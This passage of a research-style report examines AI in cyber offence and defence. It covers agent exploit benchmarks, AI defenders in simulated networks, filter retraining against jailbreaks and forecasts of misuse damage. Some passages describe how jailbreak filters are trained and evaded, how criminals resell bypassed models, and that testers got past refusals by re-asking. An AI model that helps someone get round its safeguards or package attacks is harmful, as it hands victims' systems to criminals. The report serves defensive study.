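Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *CyberChainBench*, which tests agents on smart contracts, the blockchain programs that hold and move money. They restored the blockchain to its state just before real thefts and asked agents to carry out the theft or patch the contract. Exploit scores rose from 17.5 percent with GPT-5.2 to 43.7 percent with GPT-5.5. Repair scores changed by at most six points, and GPT-5.5 reached only 23.4 percent.

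Keeping the service running was again the hard part. GPT-5.5's patches stopped the original theft in 47.9 percent of cases, but about half of those patches also blocked legitimate transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9 percent of the thefts, but legitimate transactions still worked in only 1.1 percent of cases.

Besides rewriting code, defenders can tighten settings, watch for intruders and respond to them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacking agent in simulated networks, first alone and then against an AI defender that could do all three. The attacker's success rates ranged from 41 to 100 percent without a defender and from 0 to 55 percent with one. In a military exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none when the defender was active.

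Fast detection alone wasn't enough. In a simulated company network, a smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times sooner than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it left the stolen passwords in place and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as it took with no defender. Several of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which has an interest in showing that such defenders are effective.

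### Learning from one example

The best measurements of how much defenders learn from one captured attack come from jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave several defences a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak methods. They then tested the defences on new attempts with the same methods, on altered versions of those methods, and on harmless requests.

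The most effective defence was a filter, a small language model that screens each request before the main model answers. The researchers had another model write 1,000 imitations of the captured attacks for each attack method, and retrained the filter on them. With a single captured example per method, the success rate of familiar attacks fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered attacks by a factor of more than 15. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

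When the researchers retrained the filter on the captured examples alone, about 12 percent of attacks still succeeded. Adding the imitations cut that to 1.3 percent. They also tried a defence that blocks particular patterns of text, much as an antivirus rule does with files. After one example, it worked well against familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect against altered ones.

These results assume that the company running the model can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Rapid response also comes too late when one harmful answer is enough to cause serious damage. Nobody in the experiment studied the new filter to design an attack that would get past it, which a seller with paying customers would have a strong reason to do.

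Later systems start from attacks that they detect themselves. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that flags unfamiliar requests and keeps training on them, reaching its best defence rate after a median of two updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Once staff confirm a new threat, AI agents write training examples, check them and retrain the filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, failing on an attack in a language that the models writing the examples handled poorly.

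The Sangfor filter also improved against three published attack methods it had not trained on. Its scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, rose from between 71 and 82 to between 92 and 97 out of 100. *AdaptiveGuard* did well against disguised requests in the same comparison but never adapted to two new kinds of harmful content, because the requests looked ordinary and its detector did not flag them.

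Retraining takes one day, compared with 30 days for a fix in the worked example with 200 buyers, because the company updates one filter for every customer. At 200 attacks a day, about 200 attacks would follow the capture instead of 6,000. But Sangfor's process starts from at least 30 examples. If each attack still had a 1 percent chance of giving defenders a usable copy, collecting 30 would take about 3,000 attacks, far more than the 200 that would happen during retraining. A company that sees every request should capture examples much more often than that, and its staff can write some themselves. None of this helps against an attacker who runs an open-weight model without a filter.

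### A kit that repeats itself and an agent that varies

Defenders could apply what they learned from one Blackhole customer's attack to the other customers' attacks, but an AI agent may attack the same machine differently every time. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models each attacked the same target 100 times with the same instructions. Every model's results and methods varied considerably from run to run, and GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies.

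Nearly all of those strategies appeared only once, so a standard statistical estimate puts the chance that the next run uses a new one at about 96 percent. A defender who had written a separate rule for every earlier strategy would have no rule for the new one. If attackers instead reused an unchanged exploit kit, one rule would catch every later attack.

That comparison probably understates how much defenders learn from an agent. Two strategies may differ only in the order of the same few steps, and all 100 runs faced the same weaknesses, which a defender could close. The researchers suggest watching for the phases that attacks pass through, such as the change from looking around to breaking in. Defenders would have to act quickly, though, because all four models launched their first exploit after about 30 seconds.

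AI can also help defenders write rules for attacks they haven't seen. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) describes a system that turns existing detection rules into rules for related attacks. In a test on two virtual machines, it produced 49 to 55 usable rules with detection rates of at least 94.1 percent, while an older method produced 15 with a rate of 86.7 percent. The percentages seem to be the share of rules that worked, since 13 out of 15 is 86.7 percent. They don't measure how many of an agent's 98 strategies such rules would catch.

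The ability to vary an attack matters most after a patch. If a patch stops only the captured exploit, someone who rented a kit has to wait for the seller to find another way in. An agent can start looking immediately, and the agents tested by Iranmanesh and colleagues found another way in in 41 percent of runs. Defenders can therefore learn enough from one captured exploit to stop a fixed kit, but against an agent they need to use that exploit to find closely related ones before the agent does.

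### Does success on a copy predict success on the real target?

The MalwareLab experiment showed that a seller can learn a lot about a script from one test on a copy of the target. Tests of AI agents are less reliable, and smart contracts provide the clearest measurement of the gap.

In February 2026 OpenAI and two partners released EVMbench, a test based on flaws from past security reviews of smart contracts. The best agent exploited 72.2 percent of a selected set of these flaws. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) then tested five agents on 22 real thefts that happened after every model in the study was released. The agents worked on copies of the blockchain from just before each theft. None of the 110 attempts to exploit the flaws succeeded, although the best agent found 65 percent of the flaws when asked only to find them.

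Memory probably explains some of the drop, since most of the earlier flaws were public before the models were released. The real cases were also harder, because agents had to look up the state of the blockchain, obtain the necessary tokens and make a profit without hints. The 110 failures give a less precise result than 110 independent tests would, because all five agents faced the same 22 thefts. An agent with a true success rate of 13 percent would fail all 22 about one time in twenty.

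The models in that experiment also date from February 2026 or earlier. Newer models can exploit contracts on a realistic copy of the blockchain, as GPT-5.5 did in CyberChainBench, where it scored 43.7 percent. But the benchmark uses thefts going back to 2020, so the models may have read about many of them, and the agents knew which function contained the flaw.

Tests on networks have similar problems. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) argues that existing tests give agents more information than a real attacker would have. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that, in more realistic tests on simulated networks, six leading AI systems still completed a substantial share of attack tasks, including some that required moving deeper into the network after the first break-in.

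Most copies also leave out the defenders. One agent took over all 16 machines in a network with no defender, but none after Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added one. Someone selling that agent could have truthfully claimed complete success based on the first test.

A large gap matters less to a buyer with many targets. In CyberChainBench, an exploit attempt with GPT-5.5 cost $2.39 on average, and the median theft in the collection had earned the attacker $49,000. If only one attempt in a thousand worked on real contracts, each success would cost about $2,400 in model fees. A real attacker would also have to pay to find the flawed function, which Huang and colleagues gave their agents.

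## Forecasts of AI misuse: adding markets to the estimate

GPT-5.5 scored 43.7 percent at exploiting smart contracts, but nobody can forecast next year's thefts from that score alone. A forecaster also needs to know how many people will try, how often, and how much they will take when they succeed. Most research on this problem assumes one person using one model, which poorly describes someone who rents a finished product from a stranger.

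### From a test score to a sum of money

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tried to make test scores useful to defenders. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven common types of attack, such as phishing and denial of service. For each type they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill. They think the main danger is that AI will reduce the time, money and skill these stages require. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, so a system that did part of the work would make it possible for people who previously lacked the resources.

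They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges, with up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It did best at avoiding detection (40 percent) and worst at exploiting flaws (about 6 percent). The researchers concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. Those scores are long out of date, but other researchers can repeat the method with newer models.

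Rodriguez and colleagues want to track the cost of attacks as statisticians track inflation, by repeatedly pricing the same "basket" of typical attacks. But inflation statistics record the prices buyers pay, while the researchers propose something closer to estimating what attackers would spend to produce an attack themselves. Many criminals rent exploit kits, so the relevant cost for them is the rent. If AI halves a kit developer's costs and the developer keeps the savings, the renter pays the same.

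An *uplift study* measures more directly how much AI helps, by giving beginners a task, letting some of them use an AI system, and comparing the results. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that such studies are expensive, that they cover only models that already exist, and that nobody can run a realistic one on a spy agency. Markets add another difficulty, because a real beginner without AI could rent a kit, so a control group with no tools makes the AI's help look larger than it is. And if AI helps one expert build a product that 200 beginners then rent, a study of beginners using a chatbot will miss that effect, which could be larger.

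Murray and colleagues, led by the nonprofit SaferAI, built the most detailed model of the steps between capability and harm. They wrote nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. In each one,

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers split each attack into necessary steps, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and estimated the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of these estimates. An attack with five steps that each work half the time succeeds about 3 percent of the time. Raising one step to 90 percent brings that to about 6 percent, while raising all five to 70 percent brings it to 17 percent. The researchers first estimated each chance for a world without useful AI, then estimated how it would change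 if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task.

Nine security experts made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected damage fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, some more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

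In surveys, experts forecast the total directly instead of estimating each step. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the $10.3 billion of 2022. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. So even in the rapid scenario, the median expert expects losses to grow more slowly than they did from 2022 to 2025. The experts may expect better defences, or they may have been reluctant to assume that such fast growth would continue.

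### Forecasts that have come due

That reluctance has caused forecasting errors before. At the end of 2024, the best AI system solved 35 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast among 421 people was that this would rise to 62 percent in a year, but it rose to 82 percent. Many forecasters had judged by how hard the benchmark looked instead of extending its trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because of the scrutiny. The same forecasters were almost exactly right about benchmarks for mathematics and machine-learning research.

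The error matters for SaferAI's model, which takes Cybench scores as an input. The model's "current" setting, from October 2025, assumed that attackers' AI could solve 55 percent of the tasks. By the end of that year, the best systems were more than halfway from that score to the 100 percent assumed in the model's hypothetical upper setting.

Forecasts of damage are harder to check. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026. The 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4 percent, and no such attack happened. This is weak evidence of skill, since someone who answers "no" to every question about a rare disaster will nearly always be right. The question also excluded criminals without ties to a state, who are the main customers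 for packaged tools.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published two forecasts. In the first, *Impact of AI on cyber threat* (January 2024), it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. Attacks did increase by most measures, but nobody has shown how much of the increase was due to AI. Mandiant's investigators didn't think AI had directly caused many of the breaches they saw in 2025.

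The later forecast, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, dates from May 2025 and makes more specific claims. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to get round the safeguards on AI models and sell the result "as a service", which would help novices, who start from a low base. Tools like MONST3R-AI fit that description fairly well. The NCSC also called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which in British government usage means a probability of roughly 25 to 35 percent. Eighteen months later, Google described exploit_agent, which needs nobody to approve its steps. Whether its attacks count as "advanced" is debatable, since it targets web applications with flaws that already have a fix. Even if they do count, that wouldn't show the forecast was wrong, because events with a 30 percent chance happen often.

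*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) predicted in May 2026 that criminal services would package AI agents' work in 18 to 36 months, or November 2027 at the earliest. Two free packages, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, were already in wide use by autumn 2026, although a polished, hosted version for criminals may still be some way off. Free software needs no business model, so a forecaster who watches only criminal services will tend to notice packaging late.

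Better data would make these checks easier. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to count the AI-enabled attacks that caused data breaches at large financial firms, but found no public source with complete figures for any year. Verizon's data include 1,300 confirmed breaches in finance, but link only 50 to large organisations. Without complete figures, it is hard to check even very high estimates. One respondent quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, thought that attacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year. That would exceed all the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The claim could still be true, because many victims never report their losses and the FBI's figures mostly cover one country.

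### What a seller changes

SaferAI's model partly accounts for markets. Its starting figures come from historical records, which already include attacks with rented kits, and one of its scenarios follows a broker who steals passwords and sells them. SaferAI estimated the broker's work in detail but only roughly estimated what the buyers do with the passwords, and it suggests linking several models together in future. But the model cannot represent a change in the market, such as a new product that makes an attack available to people who couldn't attempt it before.

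The number of attackers is the clearest example of a quantity that a model's test scores alone don't determine. It also depends on the price, how much help the seller offers and whether a forum lets novices in. It varies widely. Blackhole had about 1,000 customers, while the leaked records of WormGPT covered about 19,000 users. In SaferAI's study, the experts disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chance that a step succeeds. Prices and customer counts could narrow that disagreement.

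In the simulated experts' estimates, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of a change in risk. The experts reasoned, among other things, that attackers lack the infrastructure for more attempts and would run a greater risk of arrest. A seller can solve the infrastructure problem by renting it to attackers. The risk of arrest remains, though it falls partly on the seller, as it did on Paunch.

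A forecaster who counts buyers but ignores how long a product works will overestimate the damage. The 200 buyers in the worked example would make 73,000 attacks in a full year, but their product stopped working after about 30 days and 6,100 attacks. The yearly figure is therefore twelve times too high unless the seller replaces the product every month. Forecasters need to estimate how often sellers replace broken products, and AI could increase that rate by making new exploits cheaper.

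Sharing a product also makes extreme years more likely. Suppose 200 attackers each build their own tool, and each tool has a 10 percent chance of working. About 20 tools will work, and the number will almost certainly be between 5 and 35. If all 200 attackers rent the same tool, the average is still 20, but nine times out of ten nobody has a working tool, and one time in ten all 200 do. SaferAI's researchers say that they should model rare, very large losses separately, and shared products are a good reason to do so.

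### An illustration: arriving early or late

The packaging lag determines how many unprotected machines a product finds. Suppose that a software company publishes a fix and that half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it every 60 days. After t days, the share still exposed is

2^(−t/60)

If a kit arrives after 294 days, the median for exploits that first reached the Russian forum in a kit, about 3 percent of the machines are exposed. If it arrives after 75 days, the median for single exploits, 42 percent are exposed, and if it arrives after a day, 99 percent are.

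The steady halving is unrealistic because some machines never get the fix. If 9 percent never do, as in the Qualys records, and the rest follow the same schedule, about 12 percent are still exposed to the late kit, nearly four times as many as under steady halving. The table adds 200 buyers. Each attacks one machine a day for 30 days, chosen at random from those vulnerable at the start, and succeeds if it is still unpatched. All the numbers are illustrative.

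| Product arrives after | Exposed, steady patching | Exposed, 9% never patched | Successes, steady patching | Successes, 9% never patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 294 days | 3% | 12% | 170 | 700 |
| 75 days | 42% | 47% | 2,100 | 2,500 |
| 1 day | 99% | 99% | 5,000 | 5,100 |

With steady patching, cutting the lag from 294 days to 75 multiplies successful attacks by more than twelve. Cutting it from 75 days to one multiplies them by only about 2.4, because 42 percent of the machines are still exposed after 75 days and the share can't rise above 100 percent. Any further gain from AI would have to come from packaging more flaws, finding more buyers or attacking before a fix is available. Some machines never get a fix, which makes speed even less valuable because slow sellers' tools work on them too.

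Faster packaging affects careful organisations most. If an organisation halves its exposed machines every 10 days, a product that arrives after 75 days finds fewer than 1 percent of them still exposed, but one that arrives after a day finds 93 percent. An organisation that takes a year to halve the number still has 57 percent exposed when the 294-day kit arrives. It was already in trouble before AI, and faster packaging less than doubles its exposure. The careful organisation still recovers much sooner, but it can no longer count on fixing its machines before the attacks begin.

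Fast patching doesn't protect users if an exploit exists before they can install the fix. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to build working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, a third of the median price of a single exploit on the Russian forum, though a seller would still have had to package it. The software's maker could close this gap by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them.

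### Time to prepare

A new ability usually appears first in a closed model, which its developer can monitor, and only later in models that anyone can download. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to such preparation.

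Toner argues that although the best model of the day costs more to train every year, the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. A government that tried to keep one dangerous ability out of circulation forever would have to watch more and more people, who would need less and less equipment. She thinks this would fail and be oppressive. She would accept short delays, though, such as developers keeping new models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting people start preparing sooner.

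*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months on cyber tasks. AISI put the gap at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, and Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months that October. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since the summer. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, but only one from November 2025 on long attacks against simulated networks, which had no active defenders.

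A gap of this length could help defenders patch old flaws. In the illustration, a fix released at the start of a ten-month buffer would be missing from about 3 percent of machines at the end, compared with about 24 percent for a four-month buffer. But the buffer would not help with flaws discovered after it ends unless defenders used the time to change how they work, for example by automating updates. Toner herself warns that hospitals or power companies may be unable to change fast enough, and that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

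Markets can make the buffer longer or shorter. Most novices can't use a newly released model until somebody packages it, and the time that takes adds to their delay. But products such as MONST3R-AI run on stolen access to closed models, so criminals may not have to wait for an open model. If the model's provider closes a stolen account, the customer can buy another key.

The seller also weakens safeguards that would stop most people acting alone. If 99 novices out of 100 fail to get round a model's restrictions, the hundredth can sell the result to the rest. People using open-weight models often don't need this step. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

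A developer can instead remove attack material from the training data. This is harder to undo than a refusal, because a criminal would have to collect the missing material and train the model on it. Few novices could do that, but a seller needs to do it only once and can spread the cost over every customer. Removing the material therefore probably delays a packaged product more than it prevents one. Developers can't remove everything useful to attackers, because programmers want the same skills in reading code and spotting mistakes. A model trained without attack material may also be worse at testing defences. A delay of a few months is still useful if defenders take advantage of it.

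### More attacks or new kinds of harm?

Most forecasters expect AI products to lead to more attacks of existing kinds. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected improved versions of existing methods to increase the volume and impact of attacks, with few new methods. Koch calls the likely change "capability packaging", meaning that most criminals won't discover flaws in an operating system but will use services that adapt public exploits and guide users after a break-in. CISA said much the same about ARTEX and similar tools.

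In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) expect a larger break with the past. They argue that AI can turn rare expertise into a commodity, and that agents might search for new flaws during an attack instead of months before it. Defenders could then no longer assume they have time to patch. They describe a possible "singularity event" for attackers, although they call their account of the future speculation.

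Both sides agree that tools are getting cheaper and faster, but they disagree about whether buying an agent lets someone do things to a well-defended target that they otherwise couldn't. SaferAI looked for this by comparing its model's estimates for small and large targets. For ransomware, AI increased the number of attackers mainly against small companies, so the estimates showed no clear shift to bigger victims. For attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more against large facilities, but successful attacks grew more against small ones. Most of these estimates came from simulated experts, so they are weak evidence either way.

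The experimental evidence suggests that AI will mainly increase the volume of attacks. AI agents have done well against undefended networks and much worse against active defenders. But a higher volume of attacks can change who gets attacked. Koch expects automated campaigns to reach mid-sized German firms that used to be too small to justify a tailored attack. These firms would face a new kind of threat, even if the techniques are old.

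The two views also imply different losses. If AI mainly increases the number of attacks, a forecaster can extrapolate from current losses, as the experts did with the FBI's figures. That method doesn't work for attacks that interrupt hospitals or power supplies. In the same Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause at least one event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Respondents most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks* takes a middle position on timing, predicting that AI will favour attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later, if they invest.

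### Where the market model fits

Phishing and fraud fit the market model best because sellers can test them cheaply and often. A seller can send a fake bank page to a thousand people in the morning and know by the evening how many typed in a password. A failed attempt costs almost nothing, and the target learns little from it. Victims are similar enough that results from one group predict results for the next, so sellers can quote a success rate that customers can soon check.

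Forecasters can use the same information, estimating fraud from the number of subscribers, the messages each one sends, the response rate and the days a page survives. Many respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected deception through deepfakes, automated targeting and personal messages to be a main cause of future losses. A model of buyers and the working life of tools should add most in these areas. Its main weakness is that people become suspicious of a trick as it spreads, so past response rates may overstate future ones.

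The model only partly fits sabotage of a power plant or a water system. A seller can test the first stage, getting into the office network, on ordinary companies. The final stage depends on the machinery at one site, which a seller can seldom copy, and testing the attack at the site itself would give it away. Few people would buy such a product, and none of them could check that it worked. SaferAI's researchers had a related problem with novel attacks. If nobody has attempted an attack before, the starting number of attackers is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero.

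Biological misuse is even further from a market for tested tools. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts expected the risk to rise if AI models passed certain tests. Nobody could show through repeated trials that a packaged method for causing such an epidemic works, as a phishing seller can for phishing. How long the method keeps working after its first use also hardly matters, because a single success would be a catastrophe.

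For attacks like these, the question about one person and one model is better. Buyers who follow the same untested package share its mistakes, so 200 of them are hardly more likely to succeed than one. If an AI model helps each of 200 people correct their own mistakes, giving each an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent.
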